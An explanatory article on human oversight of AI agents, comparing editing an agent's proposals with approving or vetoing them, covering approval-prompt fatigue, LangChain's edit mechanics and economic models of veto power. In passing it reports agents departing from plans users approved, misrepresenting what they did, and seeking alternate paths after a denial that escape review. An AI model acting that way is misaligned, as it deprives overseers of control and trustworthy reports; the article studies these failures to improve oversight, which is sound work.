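# Human oversight by editing AI proposals instead of approving or vetoing them

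## What it means to edit a proposal instead of approving or vetoing it

Editing an AI agent's proposal means that a human overseer changes what the agent proposes to do and lets the changed version take effect. It falls between yes and no, the two answers that most approval prompts offer. People have long reviewed each other's work this way, as when a manager trims a budget request before signing it or a newspaper editor rewrites a paragraph before printing it. The practice is newer with AI agents, and it is less obvious that it makes the outcome safer.

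An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for help planning a wedding. The agent might research venues, compare prices and draw up a timeline and a budget. The agent's plan is the list of steps it intends to take. A tool call is a request for other software to carry out one action. It contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it, which programmers call arguments. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, when a developer defines the tool, the model only returns the written call, and the developer's application runs it. A human reviewer can step in after the model writes the call and before the application runs it.

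### Five answers to one request

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order 400 units of a part at $12 each, for a total of $4,800, and must ask first. The order is a proposal, which here means anything an agent or a person submits for review before it takes effect. The reviewer can respond in up to five ways.

| Answer | What happens to the order | Who wrote the version that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
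| Approve | 400 units go through as proposed | The agent |
| Edit | The reviewer changes the supplier, the quantity or the delivery date, and the changed order goes through | The agent and the reviewer |
| Partial approval | The reviewer grants some of the 400 units and refuses the rest | The agent and the reviewer |
| Return for revision | The reviewer sends the order back with a comment, and the agent submits a new one | The agent |
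| Reject | No order goes out | Nobody |

In veto-only review, the reviewer can only approve or reject a proposal. Partial approval is a limited form of editing, since the reviewer can remove parts of the proposal but not add to it.

Which of these answers a reviewer can give depends on the software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 of them pause to ask a person for approval while the agent is running. The simplest prompts offer only yes and no. The most common design also lets the user choose "always allow" to avoid seeing the same question again. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve an action, reject it or edit its parameters before it goes ahead. Devin, a coding agent, and Microsoft's Agent Framework let reviewers attach comments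 or modifications. Editing therefore exists in production software, but a person whose agent asks about commands all day will mostly see options to approve, reject or always allow them.

An edit can refine the agent's decision by improving how it is worded or carried out, or substitute a different decision. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) include an optional flag to distinguish the two, because their records would otherwise be identical. They think many refining edits would suggest that the agent makes good decisions but words or carries them out poorly, while many substituting edits would suggest that it makes bad decisions.

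It can be hard to tell whether an edit revises a decision or makes a new one. In one sample record, a reviewer warms up the tone of a reply to a customer with a damaged order and adds a sentence saying the company has requested a goodwill credit. The record marks this as the same decision, but most people would call an offer of money a new one. The added sentence is also true only if someone actually requests the credit.

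European law explicitly names only some of these answers. Under the EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The list doesn't mention editing an output and using the edited version, though a generous reading of "override" would cover it. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I.

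### What an edit can touch

In the purchasing case, the goal might be to keep a workshop supplied until spring. The plan would be to check the stock, compare suppliers, place an order and pay the invoice. Placing the order is a single action, and the quantity of 400 is one of its arguments. The agent may also produce a finished draft, such as an email to the supplier. A reviewer could change any of these.

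The effect of an edit depends on what the agent has already worked out. If the reviewer changes the goal to "until January" before the agent has planned anything, the agent derives the quantity, price and payment from the new goal. If the reviewer changes the quantity on a finished order, the order may still contain every figure that the agent derived from the old quantity.

Developers who supervise coding agents already intervene at several of these levels. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts their efforts into four forms: setting limits and supplying context before the task, drafting the plan with the agent, watching it work and interrupting, and correcting the output afterwards. The review tool in *AgentClick* (2026) supports many of the same interventions. The agent submits its emails, plans and code to a page in the user's browser and waits while the user edits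 and approves them. The user can also have a correction stored in the agent's memory for later sessions, which helps only if the correction was right.

In the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most approval prompts concern single commands, and the reviewer often sees only the raw command on one line. Richer displays, such as a summary of the plan or a comparison of a file before and after, come with kinds of approval that agents request less often. This makes editing harder, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a command can still approve it but can hardly improve it.

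### Why yes and no are under pressure

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show whether users review carefully, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

A more telling trial planted dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command (nothing dangerous could run), and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier passes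 or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so 110 got past both. Testers did worse in long sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made some of them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The trial counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier stops harmless ones. These limitations don't come close to accounting for the gap between the testers and the classifier, since someone guarding a live database would have to be more than six times as watchful as the testers to match it. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude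 Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Many users no longer answer permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness more than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that gaps in user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall under both). For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine,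 but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

People push back when they have something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic does not report how many of those users wanted to drop the plan and how many wanted to keep most of it and change one step. A veto does not suit the second group. Blocking a command also doesn't tell the agent what would be acceptable instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. If the agent's next attempt doesn't trigger a prompt, the reviewer may never see it.

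*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent must finish their own task while judging a fast stream of reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results, so approving becomes a reflex. Meanwhile, the agent takes over the work that used to maintain the person's skills and understanding of the situation. This second point comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim,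 which tired people will approve even faster.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Figures support the claim about fatigue within a session, including the fall from 17% to 5%. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' accounts of their own experience. The training loop is a conjecture. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authority to act. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting may be harder.

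Their remedies include showing reviewers a whole batch of changes at once, offering several options instead of one, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. Like editing, these make the reviewer engage with the content. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, though, editing also depends on skills that reviewers are losing. A tired reviewer takes a bigger risk by rewriting a proposal on a hunch than by rejecting it, because the rewrite takes effect, while a rejection usually just causes a delay.

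### The order for 400 units

The purchasing agent's supplier charges $12 a unit for orders of 300 units or more and $14 a unit for smaller orders.

The reviewer thinks 400 units is too many, changes the quantity to 250 and lets the order go ahead. The smaller order no longer qualifies for the $12 unit price, so it costs 250 × $14 = $3,500 and saves $1,300 rather than $1,800. The payment step still uses the price from the agent's original proposal, so it computes 250 × $12 = $3,000 and leaves the supplier $500 short. An order of 300 units would have cost 300 × $12 = $3,600, so the workshop could have had 50 more parts for another $100.

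Whether the short payment occurs depends on what the software recalculates after an edit. The poor bargain is an error of judgement that recalculating would not fix. Even if the payment step sent the correct $3,500, the workshop would still have paid nearly the price of 300 parts for 250. The reviewer may have had a good reason for the change, such as a shelf that holds no more than 250 parts, but a reviewer who did not know about the price break could not have weighed that reason against the discount.

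All this followed from a partial approval, about the mildest edit there is, in which the reviewer only cut part of the proposal. Cutting feels safe because the result is smaller than what the agent proposed. Whether this cut was an improvement depends on how many parts the workshop needed. Either way, the $500 shortfall is an edit-induced error because the reviewer's change introduced it.

Under veto-only review, the reviewer could have made the mistake of approving a wasteful order or blocking a sound one, but any order that took effect would have been one the agent wrote and the reviewer had a chance to check. When the reviewer instead changed the agent's 400 to 250, they became a co-author of the order, and nobody checked the new number because the procedure has no step for reviewing the reviewer's edits.

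Returning the order with the comment "no more than 250, please" would have kept the two roles separate. An agent with access to the price list could have proposed 250 units at $14 or asked whether 300 might be acceptable, and the reviewer would have looked again. But this adds another wait and another prompt, and according to Anthropic's figures, people get worse at reading prompts as they pile up.

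Shahid and colleagues warn against treating recorded edits as ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. For the same reason, judging the review itself when reviewers can edit proposals requires measuring the share of faulty proposals that come out right (the repair rate) and the share of sound ones that come out wrong (the harm rate), not just counting the bad proposals that reviewers stop. A log that counted only interventions would record the 250-unit order as a success.

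## How agent software carries out a reviewer's edit

If a reviewer edits a tool call, ordinary software runs the edited call, so the agent's model can't depart from it. But if the reviewer edits a plan, the model has to read the new plan and act on it, and it may not do so. The model also decides what to do after an edited tool call has run, and the best-known fault in this kind of software arose at that step.

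### One edited call from start to finish

LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware is code that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call the model writes against the developer's list of tools that need a person's decision. In an example from LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them, and the model writes three calls at once. The first only reads data, so it runs immediately. The other two pause for a person's decision. The second would save the old orders to `orders_archive.csv`, and the third would delete every order from before 2025 from the database.

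LangGraph, the LangChain library that runs the agent, saves the state of the run so that it can resume later. The developer must provide the storage. LangChain recommends in-memory storage for testing only, because a restart before the reviewer responds would erase the saved state.

The reviewer sees the tool's name and arguments. For each tool, the developer chooses which of four possible answers the reviewer can give.

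| Decision | What the software does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the call as the model wrote it | The tool's result |
| Edit | Runs the call with the reviewer's arguments | A notice that a reviewer replaced the call, then the tool's result |
| Reject | Skips the call | The reviewer's reason, or a default message not to retry the call |
| Respond | Skips the call | The reviewer's own words, as if the tool had succeeded |

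The fourth answer is for tools that only ask a person something. It is the wrong way to refuse an action, because if a reviewer answered a proposed email with "no, don't send this", the model would receive those words as the output of a successful call. LangChain has no separate option for returning a proposal for revision, but rejecting it with a comment has the same effect if the agent then tries again.

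If the reviewer wants the archive in another folder and changes the path to `archive/orders_2024.csv`, the answer must still contain every argument, including the unchanged ones. LangGraph checks the arguments against the tool's schema, where the developer has defined each argument and its type. If the answer leaves out the file's contents, LangGraph rejects it, reports the missing field and saves nothing, so the reviewer can try again. Once the answer passes, the tool writes the file to the new folder.

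This check catches missing arguments and arguments of the wrong type, but not a misspelt folder, because any text is a valid path. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, LangGraph doesn't check edits to tools whose arguments the developer described in raw JSON, and the developer's extra validation rules run only when the tool does.

The check also belongs to per-call mode, a newer setting in which each call pauses separately. By default, LangChain still uses batched mode, in which one pause covers every waiting call and the reviewer's software returns a list of decisions in the same order. An edit in batched mode can replace one tool with another, such as changing a request to write a file into a database command. Per-call mode doesn't allow this. LangChain added per-call mode to the Python package in version 1.4.6, and its *Changelog* dates the JavaScript equivalent to 15 October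 2026. LangChain recommends the mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

Per-call mode introduces a risk of running tools twice. If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other calls may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools again. A reviewer who approved an email but made a mistake in an edit to another call could send the email twice when correcting the mistake. LangChain advises developers to check all the answers before sending them, or to send them one at a time.

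In either mode, a developer can add a rule so that only some calls to a tool pause, such as file writes outside a particular folder. The software applies the rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the original call, even if the reviewer rejected or edited it. For example, a rule that pauses payments when the account balance is low could let a rejected payment through if money arrived during the review. LangChain therefore requires rules that always give the same result for the same call.

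### What the model learns about the edit

An agent's language model works from a written history of the conversation, which it receives again at each step. After the edit, that history contains the user's request, the model's original call and the result of the edited call. Without an explanation, the history would contain a call for a file called `orders_archive.csv` followed by confirmation of a file called `archive/orders_2024.csv`. The model might treat this as a mistake and try again, or later look for a file that doesn't exist.

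LangChain therefore puts a notice in front of the tool's result. According to the notice, a human reviewer replaced the call on purpose, and the call in the model's message is not the one that ran. It then gives the arguments the tool ran with and adds the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword the notice or turn it off.

The notice doesn't include the reviewer's reason for the edit. A rejection has a field for a reason, but an edit contains only the new call. The notice records that this file went into the archive folder, but not whether the next one should go there too.

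In the JavaScript version, the notice appears only in per-call mode, according to LangChain's *Human in the loop*. That version also labels the messages it creates after a rejection or a response, so that an app can distinguish them from real tool output, but it doesn't label the output of an edited call. So in the default batched mode, the result of an edited call looks the same as that of an approved one.

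### Agents that repeated the original call

In the autumn of 2025, LangChain users found that agents sometimes proposed the original call again after a reviewer had edited it. One user, lesong36, filed a bug report with a full log, *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision* (GitHub issue 33787). The agent, running OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model, had to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". During review, lesong36 changed the subject to "this is a test" and the body to "don't reply". The edited email went out, and the agent then proposed a second one with the original subject and body.

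The second email also needed approval before it could go out, but lesong36 had to reject an email that the edit was supposed to have replaced. A reviewer who habitually approves everything would have sent both emails.

The call in the agent's history already had the new subject and body, so the log doesn't support the idea that the model was still reading its old call. Only the user's request still had the old ones. lesong36 concluded that the agent had compared the request with the result and decided that the job wasn't done. But the agent also read the same incoming email twice, which had nothing to do with the edit, so this model may simply have been prone to repeating itself.

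Another user, hopegood, reported the same behaviour more briefly in issue 33784, *when using human-in-the-loop, i find that the llm recall the same tool*. An outside contributor, zhangzhefang-github (2025), proposed a fix on 3 November and reworked it repeatedly over the next few days. The first version assumed that LangGraph wasn't saving the edited call properly, which seems inconsistent with lesong36's log. Later versions added a message about the edit before the tool ran and a reminder afterwards. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to repeat the call, so the contributor rewrote the reminder to put key phrases in capitals and state that the task was complete.

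Then OpenAI's service began rejecting these conversations, because it requires a tool's result to come directly after the call and the first of the new messages came between them. The contributor's tests had missed the problem because they used a stand-in model that didn't enforce the rule. zhangzhefang-github moved the text into the model's own message, which created a risk that the model would treat it as something it had written. sydney-runkle, who reviewed the work for LangChain, called this "a super tricky problem to solve" and was wary of over-engineering the prompts.

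LangChain's current design is simpler. It puts the notice in the tool's result, so nothing comes between the call and the result, and the history keeps the model's original call. JavaScript developers waited almost a year for this design, because the JavaScript version supports the notice only in per-call mode. Nobody in these discussions measured how often agents repeated a call, with or without a notice. The models they named are now old, and newer ones may handle edits better.

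### Small edits, and no edits to SQL

LangChain still advises reviewers to make changes "conservatively", because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. In the email case, correcting a typo in the address still fulfills the user's request, but if the reviewer changes the recipient to a different person, the request looks unfulfilled, and a model that goes by the request might send the email again.

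This advice favours edits that refine the agent's decision over edits that replace it. That is awkward for oversight, since reviewers most need to replace a decision when it is a bad one. In those cases, rejecting the call with an explanation is probably safer, because the model receives the reason for the refusal and the reviewer sees the new call before it runs.

LangChain's Python examples let a reviewer approve or reject a call to the tool that runs SQL, the standard language for database commands, but not edit it. LangChain gives no reason for this. It probably isn't a firm principle, because an older LangChain guide, *Review Tool Calls*, uses an SQL command as its first example of a call and includes changing the call by hand among the usual responses.

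There are good reasons for the restriction anyway. The command in the archive example is `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'`. If a reviewer changed the date and accidentally typed `>` instead of `<`, the command would delete the new orders and keep the old ones. If the reviewer removed everything after `orders`, it would empty the table. Either version would pass the schema check, which requires only a piece of text, and would run immediately. A misplaced file is usually easier to fix, which may be why the same examples allow edits to file writes.

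### Other ways to handle a changed call

Some toolkits don't let reviewers edit a proposed action. In Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the reviewer can only approve or cancel the call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, has a similar option called user confirmation, where the user can only confirm or deny the action.

Bedrock also has an option called return of control, in which the service sends the action's name and arguments to the developer's application. The application carries out the action and sends back the result. The developer can add a form that lets a person change the arguments first, but then has to do everything that LangChain's middleware does, including checking the new values and telling the agent that they changed. If the application returns only the result, the agent may be as confused as lesong36's was.

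In CHAP, the draft standard that Shahid and colleagues designed, the record of an edit contains a reference to the version before the edit, a list of the individual changes, the finished version, the reviewer's name and the reason. LangChain's edit answer, in contrast, has no field for a reason and doesn't list what changed. CHAP also requires the software that manages the shared workspace to save any change of state and its log entry together, so neither can exist without the other.

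CHAP has an optional flag that marks whether an edit refines the AI's proposal or substitutes for it. The flag is weaker than the rest of the record because it is purely informational and CHAP has no rules for using it, so two companies' figures could be hard to compare. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also doesn't stop a reviewer from approving work without reading it.

CHAP allows a second check on a reviewer's edit. In one scenario, an agent proposes a credit for a customer and a reviewer changes the amount. The new amount is above the company's limit, so the case goes to another reviewer before the company issues the credit. Of the designs discussed here, this is the only one in which an edit can trigger a review. The second check depends on the company having set a limit, and an edit that kept the amount below it would go through unchecked.

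### Editing in place or sending the work back

Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data-processing jobs, supports both approaches. It has a one-time gate at which a person approves, edits or rejects a model's output. Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* treats this separately from a review loop, in which the reviewer comments on the output and the agent sends back a new version. The reviewer can't submit anything else while the agent is working, according to Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*. The loop ends when the reviewer approves or rejects the output, or when it reaches a limit on time or number of rounds.

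The loop takes longer, but the agent can revise the rest of its work to fit the comment. An edit in place changes only what the reviewer touches. Suppose the agent in the archive example had also written a call to email `orders_archive.csv` to the accounts team. After the reviewer moved the file, the email call would still refer to the old location. The edit notice could help the model with calls it hadn't written yet, but the email call would already be waiting for approval. The same thing happened in the 400-unit order, where the payment step kept the old price.

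Sending back a single call doesn't solve this completely. If the reviewer rejects the file write and asks for a different folder, the pending email still has the old file name, and the reviewer has to notice it and reject it too. Airflow's loop avoids this problem by sending back the whole output, but the agent may then also change parts the reviewer was happy with, so the reviewer has to reread all of it or rely on a display of the differences.

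Some errors come from a mismatch between tool calls, so a reviewer can't fix them by editing a single call. In LangChain's archive example, the file contains one order, but the delete command returns a count of 42 removed. The tools are dummies that return fixed text, but on a real database those figures would mean that 41 orders were permanently lost. A reviewer focused on improving the file's path could easily miss the mismatch, since each call looks reasonable by itself. LangChain's sample reviewer approves the file write and rejects the deletion with the comment "Archive the rows before deleting them." The agent can then check what it saved before it proposes the deletion again.

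Editing in place makes most sense for a value that nothing else depends on, such as the wording of an email or the name of a file that no later step uses. When other steps depend on the value, the extra review is usually worth the delay.

### Whether the agent follows an edited plan

A reviewer can also edit the plan, before the agent has written any calls that could become out of date. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025 for tasks on the web, shows the agent's plan as a list of steps and lets the user add, delete or rewrite steps before accepting it. An example in smolagents, a library for building agents from the company Hugging Face, pauses after the agent writes a plan and lets the user approve it, change it or cancel the run. If the user changes the plan, the new version replaces the original in the agent's memory.

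In smolagents, the edited plan replaces the original in the agent's memory, so the model reads it as its own from then on. This avoids the mismatch that LangChain needs a notice to explain. But a developer who wanted to measure how often users change plans, or to learn from their edits, would have to save the original elsewhere.

AgentClick also lets users edit plans, but the agent itself submits the work for review, so users depend on the agent to submit everything that matters.

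None of these editors can make the agent keep to the plan. When a reviewer edits a tool call, the software runs the call with exactly the edited arguments. But an edited plan is only text that the model reads before choosing each action itself. In a taxonomy of agent failures, *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes a paraphrased complaint from one user: "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

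They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 763 of these (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. This was the third most common of 23 kinds of failure, after running on without making progress (1,017 cases) and ignoring an explicit instruction (863).

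These figures show that the problem is familiar, but they don't measure how often it happens. People are more likely to post about an agent that went wrong than one that did what they asked. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each kind of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it. The 763 cases include departures from plans that nobody edited, and some may not involve a written plan. However, the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample, so the posts probably contain more cases than it counted.

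Failures to follow instructions, plans and expected procedures fell from 31% of reported failures at the start of the period to 21% at the end, which is a sign of improvement. But part of the fall could come from growth in other kinds of complaints, and complaints about wasted time and resources did make up a growing share.

A user who edits a plan therefore needs a way to check that the agent followed it. The agent's summary isn't enough, because in another 679 of the reported cases the agent had misrepresented what it did. The tool calls are better evidence. If the agent tries to make a call for a step the user removed, a pause before the call lets the user stop it. Magentic-UI combines the two kinds of review. Even after the user has accepted the plan, it asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo.

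## What formal models say about the power to amend and the power to veto

Economists and political scientists have compared amending with vetoing since the 1970s, mostly with legislatures and company managers in mind. In their models, a reviewer who knows exactly what they want gains a lot from being able to amend, but one who knows less than the proposer can be better off without that power.

### What a proposer can get past a veto

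*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a default level already fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero.

Suppose the default budget is 0, a single reviewer wants 4 and the proposer wants 10. The reviewer minds overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, so a budget of 8 is as bad as 0. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes (if they said no, the proposer would ask for slightly less than 8). The proposer therefore asks for 8, and the reviewer approves it. The reviewer can veto any proposal but ends up no better off than with no budget at all. A reviewer who could amend the proposal would change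 the 8 to 4.

The worse the default, the more the proposer can get. With a default of 2, the reviewer would accept nothing above 6. With a default of −2, which might mean that a rejection leaves a debt, the proposer could get the full 10. Romer and Rosenthal used this to criticise bills in Congress that would have made federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years. If most people wanted to keep a programme, the threat of no funding could push up its approved budget. They suggested testing the model on Oregon's school districts, where how much a district could spend without a vote depended on its spending in 1916, but they didn't yet have results.

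The reviewer's loss also depends on what the proposer wants. If the proposer wanted only 5, it would propose 5, and the reviewer would lose 1 rather than 4 by being unable to amend.

The model allows only one offer, so the reviewer can't hold out for a better one. If the proposer will try again after a rejection, a patient reviewer can reject the 8 and wait. In a legislature, repeated offers can instead help the proposer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, find that an agenda setter who can make a new proposal after each vote gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. She can win each round with a different majority. A single reviewer with settled preferences can always refuse to move to something worse, so the result doesn't carry over to that case.

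### Why a reviewer might give up the power to amend

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the reviewer knows that 4 is the right number. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, dropped that assumption. They wanted to explain why the US House of Representatives, which sets its own rules, often bars amendments to its committees' bills. The House can replace a committee's bill with anything it likes under an open rule, but can only choose between the bill and the status quo under a closed rule.

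In the model, the House first commits to a rule, when nobody knows what a policy will lead to. The committee can then spend resources to find out. The House sees whether the committee did the research but not what it learned. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and its ideal one.

For example, suppose a workshop needs between 0 and 1,000 parts, with every number equally likely. Only the buyer can find out how many, and the buyer always wants to order 100 more than the workshop needs. The manager who reviews the order wants to order exactly what it needs.

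Under an open rule, the manager would take 100 off any request they believed. The buyer would then add 200, the manager would take off 200, and so on, so the manager can't trust any exact figure. At best, the buyer can credibly tell the manager whether the need is below or above 300. The manager orders 150 in the first case and 650 in the second. The dividing line is 300 because a buyer who knows the need is 300 wants 400 parts, which is equally far from 150 and 650.

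Now suppose the manager can't amend the request, and a rejection means a standard order of 500. If the need is below 400 or above 800, the buyer asks for 100 more than the need. The manager agrees because the alternative is worse. For a need of 200, for example, an order of 300 is better than 500. The manager can work out the exact need from the request but can't cut the extra 100. Between 400 and 800, the buyer reveals less. The standard order stands for needs from 400 to 600, and the buyer asks for 900 whenever the need is between 600 and 800. Even so, the manager's orders are closer to the need on the whole than under the open rule. The buyer also has more reason to do the research, and would accept a cost about two-thirds higher.

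The closed rule is better for the manager only if the two sides want similar things. With a range of 1,000 parts, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas favour it whenever the buyer wants up to about 160 parts too many. Between 160 and 200, it is better only if the research costs too much for the buyer to bother under an open rule. Above 200, the manager should keep the power to amend. If the buyer wanted 220 extra parts, a closed rule would leave the manager worse off than ordering 500 without any information. (When research costs so much that the buyer never does it, the choice of rule makes no difference.)

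Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a manager does better to let a better-informed agent decide without review than to ask for advice and then decide, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the manager's uncertainty. A buyer deciding alone, for example, would order 100 parts too many every time, but the manager typically makes a larger error after a vague request. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the manager than full delegation, except when the conflict is extreme.

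Mylovanov (2004) showed in *Veto-Based Delegation* that a veto can do better if the manager chooses the default. When the buyer always leans in the same direction, a veto with the right default can match any other arrangement, including full delegation. In the workshop, the best default is an order of 900. The buyer gets 100 more than the need, up to that limit, and the manager rejects anything higher. The table applies these models to the workshop. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

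| Arrangement | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|
| Manager orders 500 without information | 289 parts |
| Buyer proposes, manager can amend | 176 parts |
| Buyer proposes, manager can veto, default order of 0 | 126 parts |
| Buyer proposes, manager can veto, default order of 500 | 124 parts |
| Buyer decides alone | 100 parts |
| Buyer proposes, manager can veto, default order of 900 | 93 parts |

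In most agent software, rejecting an action usually means that nothing happens, so the 900-part default is of little use and the order of 0 is the closer match. With a default of 0, the veto does better than amending but worse than leaving the buyer alone.

Mylovanov also shows how the power to amend can undo the best arrangement. Suppose the manager could impose an order of 500 as well as the default of 900. The manager would infer from a request for 550 that the buyer needs 450, and would change the order to 500, which is closer to that need. But a buyer who expected this edit would stop making requests that reveal the need.

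Two other models favour the veto for different reasons. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) finds that a veto beats full delegation if it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects and such projects are common enough. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) considers an agent who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. It finds that a veto is the best arrangement if the reviewer is more averse than the agent to the risks of departing from the status quo. A program that pushed to finish every task regardless of circumstances would resemble that agent.

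People don't always hide information as much as these models predict. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers chose among three projects, but only the worker knew which was best. In three of the four possible situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's favourite paid the reverse. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted their messages when they didn't. The messages were more informative than the simpler theories predicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may make honesty worthwhile even for calculating workers. The open rule may therefore do less harm in practice than the workshop figures suggest, at least when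 the two sides usually agree.

### What an edit reveals about the reviewer

In the models above, information flows from the proposer to the reviewer, but an edit also sends information back. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any human response to a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. For example, turning a robot off is a choice to stop it rather than let it continue. The robot can then work out which preferences would make that choice likely.

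Their formula for the probability that a person picks option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) / the sum of exp(β × *r*) over all the options,

where *r* is how much the person values the result and β is how reliably they choose the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. When β is zero, the choice is random and reveals nothing.

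A yes or no carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among 16 versions of a proposal carries up to 4 bits, because 16 is 2⁴. Reaching either maximum requires every answer to be equally likely. If reviewers approve 97% of requests, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts, the average answer carries only about 0.19 bits. If they could choose among 16 versions but still left 97% of proposals unchanged and spread their edits evenly over the other 15 versions, the average would be only about 0.31 bits. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and at that rate a yes or no carries about 0.96 bits. How often reviewers engage with a proposal can therefore matter more than how many options they have.

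Interpreting an edit correctly also requires knowing what else the reviewer could have done. Suppose the 16 versions combine four suppliers with four quantities, but the review form lets the reviewer change only the quantity. A reviewer who dislikes the supplier may just reduce the quantity. If the agent's software treats the edit as a free choice among all 16 versions, it will infer that the reviewer prefers this supplier to the other three, even though the edit carries at most 2 bits of information, all about quantity. The same problem arises when the form allows every change but some take more work, such as finding another supplier's price list. Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options unstated is risky because the robot's designers may get it wrong.

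A correction to a robot's path can be interpreted in two ways. One compares the new path only with the robot's original path. The other compares it with the result of every push the person could have given, which reveals more about the person's preferences if they considered those alternatives. In the 400-unit order, the first interpretation implies that the reviewer prefers 250 units to 400. The second also implies that the reviewer prefers 250 units for $3,500 to 300 for $3,600, but the reviewer didn't know about the price break and never made that comparison.

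Repeated mistakes make this worse. With β set at 3, software that starts with equal probability on two options will assign 95% to the one favored by the first edit, and 99.8% after a second edit in the same direction. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining responses treats each one as separate evidence. If both edits come from the same misunderstanding about prices, the second adds no information, but the probability still rises. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong model of the person may do more harm by adapting than by following a hand-written goal.

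How a person intervenes can also be informative. Someone who turns a robot off when they could have corrected it has probably decided that a correction wouldn't be enough. A reviewer who rejects an order instead of editing it may have made the same judgment, or may have been in a hurry.

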